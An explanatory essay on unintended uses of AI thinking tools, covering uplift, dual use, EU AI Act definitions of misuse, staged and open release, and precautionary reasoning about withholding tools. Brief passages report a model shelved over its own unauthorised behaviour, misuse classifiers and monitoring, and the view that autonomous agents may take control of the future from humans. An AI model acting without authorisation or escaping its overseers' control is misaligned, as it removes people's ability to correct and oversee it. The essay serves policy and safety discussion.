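# Unintended uses of AI tools that augment human thinking, and the case for caution before release

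## What these tools are and what counts as an unintended use

A cognitive augmentation tool is an AI system, or an interface to one, that extends a person's thinking while the person still sets the aims. People use such tools to search literature, draft and criticise text, compare plans and estimate what is likely to happen. The makers mostly have ordinary work in mind, such as a student's essay or a company's budget. Other people find uses the makers didn't intend, and some of those do harm. A maker therefore has to decide before release who should get the tool, in what form and how soon. Some writers would hold powerful tools back, others would publish them openly, and a third group would put protective uses first and widen access in stages.

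The most familiar example is the chat assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. The user asks a question, reads the answer, objects and asks again, often going through several rounds before getting a useful reply.

Loom, an interface written by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, displays several of the model's continuations of the same passage as branches of a tree. The user steers by picking a branch, editing it, branching again from there, or going back to try another, and can explore many lines of thought that a single reply would not have shown. Loom is a working example in "cyborgism", a proposal that AI safety researchers do their thinking in close combination with such models.

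Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) proposes a scenario-planning aid that takes a description of a situation and a possible action. It simulates hundreds of ways the situation could unfold, then reports which outcomes were common and which events led to one outcome rather than another.

### From Engelbart's "clerk" to AI extenders

The idea of augmenting human thinking is older than today's AI tools. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force's research office, Engelbart (1962) set out to improve people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He imagined an architect at a screen with a computer "clerk" that draws the hillside, moves the walls on command and works out when a window will dazzle drivers on the road above. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person together with their artifacts, language and methods.

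Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, applied this idea to modern AI. They define a cognitive extender as an external element, physical or virtual, so closely coupled to a person's thinking that all of its benefit, or more than all, is lost when it is removed. They place extension between outsourcing and internalisation. In outsourcing, a person hands over a whole task, such as sending a novel for machine translation, and collects the result. In internalisation, the person learns the machine's method and no longer needs the machine. In extension, a translator gives the program the passages it handles well, knows where it fails and corrects the rest, and can do better than either would alone.

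Erler and Müller (2023), in *AI as IA*, use a broader term, "intellectual augmentation", for improvements in decision-making and mental performance, whether or not the person's own abilities change. They reserve "enhancement" for technology that takes a person's own functioning beyond the normal. A calculator does not count as enhancement, because it does the sum without making anyone better at arithmetic.

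The broader term is more useful for decisions about release. Someone who consults a chat assistant twice is not deeply coupled to it, yet two good answers at the right moment may be all that a project was missing. The condition about aims still excludes some systems, since one that receives a goal and then runs the project alone is automation. But the same product can augment its user's thinking or automate the work, depending on how much the user hands over, and many assistants now carry out long tasks by themselves.

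### Why nobody can list the uses

Engelbart's report also explains why a thinking tool has no fixed list of uses. Every intellectual task breaks down into smaller ones, and very different tasks have large parts in common. Writing a memo takes planning, developing the subject matter, composing, producing copies and distributing them. Writing is in turn part of organising a committee or changing a policy. A tool that improves composing therefore improves every task that involves composing.

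Speeding up one task can also change how a person does other work. Engelbart described an imaginary writing machine that could copy passages from old drafts, roughly what a word processor does now. Quick copying makes redrafting easier, which lets a writer follow more tangled trains of thought, and that makes it worth keeping files the writer would not otherwise have kept. One small improvement, he argued, could have "far-reaching effects throughout the rest of your capability hierarchy". He added that no existing theory was adequate for evaluating the performance of the whole system, so improving it would take experiments. Measuring how well a tool drafts gives its maker little idea of what people will draft with it.

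AI can play a part in many of these shared steps. Hernández-Orallo and Vold describe fourteen areas in which it could extend cognition, including attention and search, planning and decision-making, and comprehension and expression. Users find more uses as they gain skill. *Thought as a Technology*, an essay from Cognitive Medium, describes how people who become fluent in an interface discover "powerful and surprising idioms" hidden within it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-ended domains" for settings where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use a system.

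A charity that wants to protect older people from telephone fraud might use an assistant that only does research in published literature. The charity asks for studies of who responds to fraudulent calls and why, then for a table of the factors those studies report. It asks which findings have held up in larger samples and which look weak. Finally, it asks how a small team with three months should order its work. The result is a leaflet and a training session for bank staff.

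A fraud ring could send the first three requests word for word. It needs the same studies and the same table, and it has just as much reason to discard the weak findings. Even the work plan might look the same if the ring describes its project as "outreach". The two projects start to differ when somebody writes the leaflet or the script for the calls, and by then the assistant may have finished its part of the work. Some harmful projects are easier to spot because they need a step that hardly anyone with a decent purpose would ask for, but searching, summarising, criticising and planning are not steps of that kind.

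### Dual use and uplift

A tool is dual use if the same capability can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives the example of a language model that developers can adapt to correct grammar and translate, but that other people can use for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords). Calling a tool dual use doesn't indicate how much harm to expect from it, since libraries and pencils are also dual use.

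The missing quantity is uplift: how much better a person does at a task with the tool than with the other resources they have. An uplift study, as Bengio and colleagues define it, compares people who have access to an AI system with a baseline, for example people who have the internet but no AI. If success means finishing the task, the simplest measure is a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the tool and the other resources) − P(success with the other resources alone)

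Suppose 10 of 100 teams finish a task with a search engine and a library, and 15 of 100 finish when they also have the assistant. The uplift is five percentage points, or a 50% increase in successes. Both descriptions are correct, but they can leave very different impressions. A rise from one team in a thousand to two in a thousand doubles the success rate but adds a tenth of a percentage point.

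An uplift figure applies to a particular task, group of people and baseline. An expert may gain little from a tool that helps a beginner a lot, and the uplift from any one tool shrinks as free alternatives improve. Uplift on one step can also be much larger than uplift on the whole project. If reading takes up a tenth of the time spent on a project, even an assistant that reads instantly saves no more than that tenth. But if a step would otherwise have stopped the person altogether, a modest tool can make the project possible.

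### Misuse, repurposing and two problems of another kind

An unintended use of a tool is one that its maker did not design it for, whether harmful, harmless or beneficial. Discussions of "unintended consequences" tend to conflate four things, and only two of them, deliberate misuse and innocent repurposing, are unintended uses.

In deliberate misuse, a person uses the tool intending to do harm, as the fraud ring did. In innocent repurposing, a person uses the tool for work its maker did not have in mind, without meaning to hurt anyone. For example, a teacher might use a scenario planner to write classroom role-plays, or an office manager might ask a writing assistant to rank job applicants. The teacher's use is probably beneficial, but the manager's may be unfair to the applicants even though nobody intended it.

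Users can lose skills as a side effect of using a tool exactly as its maker advertised. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition of an extender allows for this, since removing the extender from someone whose thinking has atrophied leaves them worse off than before they had it. Erler and Müller doubt that losing a skill is always regrettable. Someone who leaves his retirement savings to a trusted adviser, human or artificial, may reasonably prefer to spend his effort elsewhere. They are more troubled by a person who defers to an AI adviser on weighty moral choices and can only repeat its reasons. Restricting access to keep out malicious users would not help either person.

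An AI system that acts outside its instructions is a further case, because the unwanted purpose or error does not come from the user. Bengio and colleagues classify such cases as malfunctions, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended, and treat them separately from malicious use. An assistant that finds a real paper for the fraud ring is working correctly and has not malfunctioned in the way that one inventing a reference has.

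Keeping a person in control does not settle who is responsible for the result. Hernández-Orallo and Vold note that the developer may then bear less responsibility, since the person using the extender would plausibly remain responsible. They also warn that regulating only autonomous systems would leave a gap, because people equipped with extenders could be a way around those rules.

### What European law means by "misuse"

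The European Union's AI Act defines some of the relevant terms. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines "intended purpose" as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions, as set out in the provider's instructions for use, promotional and sales materials, and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use that does not fit the intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems".

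White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), a law firm's guide, objects that the second definition does not specify whose intention counts. The objection looks mistaken, since the definition of intended purpose names the provider.

The more serious difficulty is that a tool for thinking barely has an intended purpose in this sense. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, calls the concept typical of product safety law but an odd fit for general-purpose AI. He reports that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies to reduce their exposure to regulation. So a provider can turn a use into a misuse by forbidding it, without changing the tool.

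An article under the same title at CEE Legal Matters describes how this could affect a customer. Suppose that Microsoft's policy forbids using Copilot, its office assistant, to filter job applications, and someone in a company screens CVs with it anyway. The company would have changed the system's intended purpose. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, the company could become a provider of such a system, with the legal obligations that brings, possibly without realising it.

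The two definitions leave out things that matter for release. They do not separate malice from convenience, so the CV screener and the fraud ring both count as misusers. A beneficial use that the documentation does not cover also counts as misuse if someone could have foreseen it. A harmful use that nobody could reasonably have foreseen does not count, and Article 3 contains no test of what is reasonable to foresee. Intended and harmful uses can also involve the same steps. A literature assistant is meant to summarise studies, so whether the ring's request departs from the intended purpose depends on whether the provider described that purpose by the task or by the aim behind it.

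For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act also uses the concept of "systemic risk", which does not require a stated purpose. It depends on a model's reach or its negative effects, though those effects must still be actual or reasonably foreseeable.

### The range of release options

Makers have more options than releasing a tool or withholding it. Solaiman placed the options for generative AI systems on a gradient of six levels, drawing on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022.

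| Level of access | What people outside can do | What the maker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly; they may not know that the system exists | Keep all use and all study in-house |
| Gradual or staged | More at each stage | Study harms and watch for misuse between stages |
| Hosted | Enter requests and read outputs through the maker's site or app | Restrict functions and revoke access |
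| Cloud or API (a connection for other software) | Build the model into their own programs, and sometimes tune it | Track activity, limit the rate of use, revoke access |
| Downloadable | Run the model themselves and weaken or disable its safety controls | Very little; misuse is hard to track |
| Fully open | All of that, and study or reuse the training data and code | Very little |

Staged release is a way of moving through the other levels over time. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, and studied possible harms with outside partners between releases. A maker can also limit access to selected people at several of these levels. These limits are easier to enforce on a hosted system than on files that one researcher can pass to another.

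The plan can also fail, as it did when Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, leaked twelve days later. A model has open weights when its maker has published them for anyone to download. People can then run and alter the model for as long as they keep a copy, so a maker can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again. Bengio and colleagues distinguish open weights from open source, which also covers things such as code, training data and documentation.

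A gradient designed for models fits tools such as Loom less well. Such an interface contains no model, so publishing it means publishing code, along with a method that others can copy. A company that runs the underlying model on its servers can still cut off a user, but nobody can cut off a user who has downloaded the weights.

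## The case for holding a tool back

Some makers would keep a thinking tool private because AI researchers who mean no harm could use it to work faster and so build a dangerous system sooner. Kees and Janus (2023) describe this worry in *Cyborgism*, where they also propose to build such tools themselves for a small group of people.

### Helping one field without helping its neighbour

The group researches alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Kees and Janus contrast this work with capabilities research, which makes AI systems more capable and brings powerful autonomous agents closer. They define an autonomous agent as a system that behaves as if it had goals and chooses actions to reach them with little human help. They expect one or more such agents to eventually take control of the long-term future from humans, unless people coordinate to prevent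 it. They wanted to get as much useful thinking as possible out of language models before then, without making such agents arrive sooner.

OpenAI's alignment plan at the time relied heavily on speeding up research by training models into automated assistants and handing them whole tasks. Kees and Janus thought this was dangerous. The language models they worked with lost track of long documents, drifted from the facts and did not keep to a goal. Fixing all those faults would mean building the missing parts of a powerful agent. Kees and Janus preferred to leave the faults alone and let a person supply what the model lacks. A Loom user cuts off the branches that wander and gradually learns how the model tends to continue a text. Erratic output even helps, because a user picking the best of many continuations wants them to differ. Kees and Janus planned to design more tools like Loom and train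 alignment researchers to think with them.

The mildest failure would be that the work produces nothing useful. Kees and Janus admit that much of the evidence for their method is anecdotal, and that toolmakers who lose touch with their users could waste all their time building things nobody needs.

The plan could also improve AI capabilities directly, because a more useful tool tends to be a more independent one. Missile design shows the same pattern. A better shape and finer aiming make a missile more accurate, but only up to a point, since nobody can predict the wind exactly. An onboard computer that corrects the course removes that limit, but the missile then does a little of its own steering. The makers of a thinking tool would be tempted to take the same step, because records of how researchers steer a model would be good material for automating the steering, and using them would save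 a lot of effort.

Kees and Janus worry most that capabilities researchers will adopt the tools. They call this "the weakest link" in their account of the risks. They start by assuming that anything they develop will probably serve both capabilities and alignment research. They see some hope that a tool might suit one field much better than the other, because capabilities research is empirical and gets quick feedback from experiments, while alignment research is wordier and more philosophical. But they don't rely on this. In their view, capabilities researchers make progress largely by trying things until something works, with little understanding of intelligence, and people who work like that might gain a lot from thinking better.

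Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, is a precedent for a tool having effects beyond its purpose. Researchers invented it to align models with human preferences. As the interface designer Matuschak (2023) points out in *Ethics of AI-based invention*, it also made much more capable models possible.

A maker can guard against the other two failures by testing the tool with its users and by refusing to automate the steering. Adoption by capabilities researchers depends on what strangers choose to do, and it becomes more likely the better the tool works. Rules against malicious use would not prevent it, because it is innocent repurposing, in the sense introduced earlier, by people doing respectable work.

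### Barriers, and why they leak

Kees and Janus propose barriers that the makers can tighten as the risk grows. The makers would start by giving no public demonstrations of new tools and avoiding "plug and play" systems that are useful right out of the box. If that seemed insufficient, they would keep significant parts of the work closed-source and carefully restrict who could use the tools. They would also have to be willing to abandon a line of work, or close the whole project, whenever the risks seemed too great.

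Even the ban on demonstrations makes some sense for a tool of this kind, because a competent programmer who has watched someone use it for ten minutes may be able to build a rough copy on top of any available model.

Kees and Janus concede that the barriers are probably much weaker for the tools that accelerate research most. A tool that takes a month to learn keeps out casual visitors, but it also keeps out most of the alignment researchers it was meant for. A mediocre tool is easy to keep secret because hardly anyone is looking for it, but if a small group using a private tool starts to produce unusually good work, outsiders have good reason to reconstruct the tool or hire someone who has used it.

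Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that at their present speeds alignment researchers need twelve years to solve their problem, and capabilities researchers need ten to build an AI that makes the solution necessary. A new tool that lets alignment researchers work 30% faster would cut their twelve years to 12 ÷ 1.3, or about 9.2.

| What happens to the tool | Alignment solved after | Dangerous AI built after | Alignment arrives |
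|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds it | 12.0 years | 10.0 years | 2.0 years late |
| Only alignment researchers get it | 9.2 years | 10.0 years | 0.8 years early |
| It leaks, and capabilities work goes 10% faster | 9.2 years | 9.1 years | 0.1 years late |
| It leaks, and capabilities work goes 40% faster | 9.2 years | 7.1 years | 2.1 years late |

A leak that helps capabilities researchers only a third as much as the tool helps alignment researchers still uses up alignment's whole lead, which is why barriers are needed. Building the tool was still worthwhile, because alignment work now finishes about seven weeks too late instead of two years, and since the dates are uncertain, a shorter expected delay improves the odds of finishing in time. Abandoning the tool would have been better only if it helped capabilities researchers somewhat more than alignment researchers, so the case for abandonment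 needs a stronger premise than the case for secrecy.

Kees and Janus published the general idea with a description of Loom and invited readers to join a community on Discord, a chat service. A group that wants recruits and criticism has to share some of its thinking. Kees and Janus also warn of the unilateralist's curse, in which one of several independent actors does something that most of them think harmful, because any of them can act alone.

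### Whether delay matters if discovery is inevitable

The developer of an interface for reading and writing with language models faced the same choice, and in *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)* argued for publishing the code. The developer reasoned that alignment research is largely reading, writing and argument, while capabilities researchers write code and run experiments and already have good tools for it. Publication would also reduce the capability overhang, the gap between what a model can do with the best methods and what people currently get from it, and so help public debate catch up.

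A critic, apparently Tamsin Leake, to whom the developer later addressed a follow-up, disagreed in the comments. Leake expects that when people discover how powerful AI is, some will be frightened and others will want to build it. Leake is unsure but leans towards thinking that the enthusiasts do more damage than the frightened can prevent, because a single strong enough project could kill everyone, so people trying to prevent that would have to stop every such project.

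If nobody advertises what AI can do, that knowledge stays disproportionately with people who have thought hard about it on their own, whom Leake expects to be more reasonable on average. Leake applies the same reasoning to tools and insights about AI, which alignment researchers should be able to get more easily than the general public, and to chat assistants. By this reasoning, the biggest complaint against OpenAI is that it turned its GPT models into a widely available product, and a public frenzy followed. In Leake's view, building the models but keeping them in-house would have left more time.

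The developer replied that people would find out anyway. If one person kept quiet about good interfaces, somebody else would design them, and humanity would suddenly face power it had no chance to prepare for. Leake answered, "I agree it's inevitable, but it can be delayed." Alignment has to be solved before powerful tools are everywhere, so each month of delay gives people another chance to solve it.

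Leake is right that inevitability doesn't settle whether to hold a tool back. A discovery that is certain to come within five years could come next month or in the fifth year, and a maker who thinks the difference unimportant has to explain why. But the argument for holding back works only if one maker's silence postpones the discovery and the people who use the extra time well gain more from it than the others lose.

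Leake claims that the tools help builders of dangerous AI more than they help alignment researchers, but measured neither effect. There is now some evidence that capabilities researchers can gain a great deal from AI tools. In 2026, METR, a research nonprofit, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. However, the estimate covers a whole company with its own models, so it is weak evidence about an interface for notes and drafts. It also does not show how much alignment researchers gained over the same year.

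The exchange changed the developer's mind on some points. The developer accepted that good tools let people experiment and stumble on insights that later feed into AI research, as happened with step-by-step prompting, and came to see closing the overhang as a preventable bad event. They also concluded that a small advantage for alignment would not justify publishing the code, and that the tool should "overwhelmingly favor alignment research". In the follow-up, the developer had still not worked out which field such interfaces help more, and admitted to finding the subject too difficult.

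### One designer's rules for himself

Matuschak wrote his essay in April 2023, after the abilities of the language model GPT-4 had shocked him and given him a growing number of ideas for interfaces. One was a new kind of reading interface with a language model working in the background. His worries were broader than those of Kees and Janus and included mass job losses, cyberattacks, disinformation and accidents. He borrowed from several moral traditions without adopting any, and emphasised that he was working out how he himself should act, not how others should.

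Matuschak's friends in San Francisco saw no problem. One told him, "you're just not that important". They thought AI was moving so quickly that nobody would notice any acceleration he caused, and a speculative reading interface seemed harmless. Matuschak thinks this is basically right about his direct effect, but he also considers his influence on others. Young technologists and designers look up to him, and his earlier work has already drawn some of them into new careers. It has also inspired many copycats, whom he relies on to turn his research into products. Startups that copy his interfaces won't necessarily share his scruples. They also attract investment, and he describes venture capital as "an almost pure force of acceleration".

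This is a good reply for someone with Matuschak's following but a weaker one for an unknown programmer. Even in his case, the friends can raise the same objection about the people he influences, who might have started similar projects without him. If twenty people start AI projects after seeing his interface, but eighteen would have started something similar that year anyway, his influence has added two projects. Matuschak doesn't say how many people imitated him or how many of them would have done the same without him. A large share might have, since a lot of money was already going into AI in 2023.

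The friends' argument also applies to the benefits of publishing. If others would soon build everything Matuschak might publish, then publishing would do little harm, but the world would also lose little if he held back. A maker who treats the harms of a release as inevitable therefore can't take full credit for its benefits.

Matuschak also asked what would happen if everyone followed his friends' reasoning that inventing AI interfaces is fine as long as the field looks low-risk and the idea seems highly beneficial. He thinks people would probably lose jobs at an unprecedented rate over the following decade. But a ban on inventing anything that displaces jobs would have ruled out the steam engine and the personal computer. A sensible rule would have to compare the speed of displacement with retraining, new demand for labour and the social safety net, and he concedes that nobody could apply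 it without clairvoyance.

He ended with tentative commitments for his own work. He won't publish or deploy an AI-based system unless he thinks it likely to bring significant social benefit, and he keeps work in progress to himself until he is confident it meets that bar. He won't work on anything likely to cause meaningful direct job losses, anything people could directly turn into a weapon, or anything that could produce disastrous accidents. That excludes self-driving cars for now, a conclusion he dislikes because so many people die in road accidents.

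Several of the rules concern publicity. He won't uncritically promote other people's AI systems on social networks, and he will present his own with "zero hype", writing more about the design ideas than the AI inside them. This resembles the ban on demonstrations in *Cyborgism*, and it is a sacrifice for him because he normally develops his thoughts in public conversation. He also wants to try some form of public participation before releasing his first AI project, and to continue it afterwards so that he can withdraw the system if the public decides against it. But he acknowledges that a single trial of a powerful enough system can do tremendous damage, so he would not rely on learning from experience where the consequences are large and irreversible.

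The remaining resolutions are more personal. He will give extra weight to effects on the least fortunate and watch for decisions he makes out of ambition or fear. He is collecting individual stories of how AI has affected people, and he will look for ways to reduce AI's harms and help the public understand it. If he comes to believe the work is corrupting him morally, he will stop.

Under these rules, Matuschak judged the reading interface acceptable for the time being. He cared a good deal about scale, and was not very worried about an AI-based invention made only for three friends. This suggests that many small toolmakers who can't decide whether to publish could easily limit a tool to a few friends instead.

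### Companies that postpone a release

A company with a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can hardly claim that its decision to release or hold back makes no difference. It can also keep the model on its own servers and release it only once a safeguard is in place. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argued in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that models had begun to approach risk thresholds that the companies had largely set themselves, so people would have to learn to refuse some releases.

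So far, companies that have held tools back have only delayed their release. OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra in August 2026 because of what it could do in cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company had held back its model Mythos for four months, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). Anthropic had also committed to pause training models that outran its ability to control them, but Axios notes that it rolled back this commitment in February 2026.

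In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that these programs, which detect harmful use of a model, were not yet good enough for more capable models. He wrote that it had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026) quotes both statements in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Amodei does not identify the models or the standard the classifiers must reach in the quoted passage, so an outsider could not tell from it when the pause should end. The pause was also partial, since Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced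 AI models to improve safety* that the company had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos.

The six-week delay in Johnson's headline was to the start of training, not to the model's public release, as Johnson says. Scripps News and WPXI both report that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

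OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that autumn. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers were concerned about the model's own unauthorised behaviour, not about what users might do with it.

A classifier is a reasonable safeguard against someone who asks for help with a cyberattack. It would be much less effective against a fraud ring whose first three requests match a charity's. It wouldn't stop the capabilities researchers who worry Kees and Janus, because they aren't misusing the tool.

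Anthropic's third measure comes closer to addressing that worry. The company is experimenting with waiting 14 days after it trains a more capable model before letting its researchers use that model to develop later ones. Security and alignment work can start as soon as the company has approved the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. For two weeks, alignment researchers have a tool that capabilities researchers do not, which is the kind of unequal access Leake wanted. A company can enforce this far more easily among its own employees than among strangers. Two weeks is a short lead, though, and Amodei himself has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models.

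Amodei does not share the wider outlook of Kees and Janus or of Leake. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. Matuschak feared that imitators would copy his inventions and leave out his ethics, but Amodei thinks rivals will copy good practices if these help a company recruit. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and reports that after a few such messages those companies almost always become much more interested in it.

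He admits that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi treats this as the main problem. Anthropic's example draws others into the race to build superintelligence as well as into better safety practice, and Zvi considers even the best current practice "woefully inadequate". Zvi accepts that the recruits' messages have an effect, but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit for the job.

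## What precautionary reasoning recommends

The makers who held tools back did so before anyone had shown that the tools would do harm. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about when that is reasonable, mostly in disputes over chemicals, crops and the climate. Their proposals make up the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a serious but unproven harm can justify restraint. The mildest of these rules only forbid using lack of proof as an excuse for doing nothing, while the strictest would stop almost any new product.

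The differences are easiest to see in an example. Suppose a company has built a research assistant that reads biology papers, criticises plans for experiments and suggests next steps. Hospitals want to use it for work on new treatments. Two outside reviewers suspect that it could also help someone with little training make a dangerous virus, and the company's one test of this was inconclusive. The company can publish the weights, host the assistant for laboratories whose identity it has checked, or keep it private.

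### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* of 1992. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Governments wrote this for states and the environment, but the reasoning also applies to a company with a risky product. If checking customers' identities is cheap and likely to help, the company should do it even if nobody has proved the assistant dangerous. Principle 15 doesn't settle whether the company should go further and keep the assistant private.

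In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) considers the weak versions of the principle sensible and close to a truism, since people buy smoke detectors without being certain of a fire. He still finds these versions useful against anyone who demands certainty before acting. In one poll, for example, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until people were sure it was a problem.

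According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the philosopher Daniel Steel reads the weak version as also excluding any decision method under which missing probabilities lead to inaction on a serious threat. Cost-benefit analysis can have this effect, because it needs a probability for each outcome, and regulators who have none may keep postponing a decision. If the company's policy is to act only on a measured probability of misuse, and its tests can't supply one, the company needs a different policy.

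Strong versions of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof from the public to the proponent of an activity, as a group of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists declared should happen at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Their statement also covers threats of any harm to health or the environment, while the Rio Declaration covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage. Under a rule like Wingspread's, the company would have to show that the assistant is safe, instead of the reviewers having to show that it is dangerous.

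A proponent who bears the burden of proof only has to reach some agreed standard of evidence, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Critics often take the burden to mean proof beyond all doubt, which no maker of a thinking tool could give, but the encyclopedia calls this a misconception. As Sunstein remarks, everything then depends on the standard. An uplift study could settle the matter if the company has to show that untrained volunteers get no further with the assistant than with the internet alone, but if the company has to show that nobody will ever misuse the assistant, it can never release it.

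The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about a product's risks. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri points out that a firm may prefer not to investigate a product that counts as safe until proven otherwise, but has a reason to investigate if it must provide evidence of safety. This is probably the best argument for a strong version for AI tools, because the maker can study a model long before anyone else can. Arcuri also considers sharing the burden. The two reviewers would first have to produce some evidence of a serious threat, and the company would then have to supply the information needed to judge it.

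Versions of the principle differ, too, in the response they demand. Sunstein quotes four from the law professor Richard Stewart.

| Version | General rule | What the company would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty about a substantial harm does not rule out regulation | It may add safeguards on the strength of the reviewers' suspicion |
| Margin of safety | Keep an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | Offer summaries of papers but leave out the experimental plans |
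| Best available technology | Use the best safeguards there are, unless the activity presents no appreciable risk | Host the assistant with the strictest identity checks and misuse filters available |
| Prohibitory | Stop the activity, unless its proponents show that it presents no appreciable risk | Keep the assistant private until a study clears it |

### Why a strong version can forbid everything

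Sunstein takes the strong precautionary principle to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He grants that the risk must have minimal scientific plausibility. He objects that the principle, in this form, "leads in no direction at all", because doing nothing and regulating strictly are also risky.

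Some risks of restraint are lost benefits. A government that requires long trials before approving a drug protects some patients from bad drugs but keeps good drugs from others. Other risks come from what people use instead. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water can make small water companies too expensive to run. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency said that when this happened, some households dug wells with even worse water.

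The company faces both problems. If it keeps the assistant private, new treatments may arrive later, and laboratories may use a rival's tool that has no misuse filters. Each is a possible risk to health, so the strong principle forbids keeping the assistant private. It also forbids publishing the weights, and even offering the hosted service, since an approved laboratory could employ someone who would misuse it.

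People still feel that the principle gives them guidance because, Sunstein argues, they look at only some of the risks. They mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and neglect how unlikely a bad outcome is. For example, people can easily picture a man-made epidemic, but hardly anyone pictures the patients who would have recovered if a treatment had arrived two years sooner.

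Defenders of the principle reply that Sunstein is attacking a version few people hold. His argument assumes that any risk, however small, triggers the principle and that the dangers of acting and not acting are roughly equal. Most versions mention severe harm, and in past cases one danger was often much greater than the other. Steel reviewed critics' examples of excessive precaution and found that many involved no regulation. Where there was regulation, it was mostly limited and fairly easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. Slow responses to real threats, by contrast, frequently led to serious and lasting harm.

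These replies refute the claim that no precautionary principle can guide anyone. But much of Sunstein's objection still holds, because somebody must compare the dangers on both sides before applying the principle. The comparison may be easy for the biology assistant, since an epidemic could be far worse than a delay. It is much harder for a literature tool that serves both a fraud ring and a charity that protects people from fraud. Steel's history is only partly reassuring here, because withholding a useful research tool for years is much more burdensome than printing a warning label.

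### Versions that come with conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. As a general rule it is far too timid. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, maximin picks the first, giving up a possible extra 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore reserves it for cases that meet four conditions, adapted from John Rawls:

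- nobody can get reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the threats are realistic.

The company has no reliable probabilities, and an epidemic is clearly unacceptable. Gardiner's version also requires that the company care little about the gains it would give up, which is a harder condition to meet. If the only choice were between publishing the weights and keeping the assistant private, those gains would include treatments for sick people, and the condition would fail. But hosting already gives the hospitals most of what they want. Publishing would add convenience and cheaper research, which the company could reasonably give up to avoid contributing to an epidemic. Gardiner's version therefore counts against open weights. It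 counts against the hosted service only if misuse by an approved laboratory is a realistic threat.

The philosopher Hopster finds that scholars of the precautionary principle all agree it requires a realistic threat, whatever else divides them. That condition is harder to apply. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US Navy's weapons well, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. A few decades before Hiroshima, almost anyone would have dismissed as fantasy the idea that two inert lumps of metal could destroy a city. People who do see a detailed route to catastrophe are often reluctant to publish it, for fear of helping someone follow it. Requiring a realistic threat therefore excludes idle fears, but also some real dangers that nobody is yet able or willing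 to describe.

Critics have also attacked Gardiner's claim that his principle captures what people find reasonable in the standard cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) sketches several precautionary practices from navigation and argues that together they capture this better than his principle does. It also rejects the idea of ranking precautionary principles from weak to strong.

The reason for focusing on the worst case also matters. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two grounds, ambiguity aversion and risk avoidance. Under ambiguity aversion, people who can't assign precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Under risk avoidance, worse scenarios deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. A good uplift study could remove the first reason for caution by supplying the missing probabilities, but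 a company motivated by risk avoidance might accept those probabilities and still hold back.

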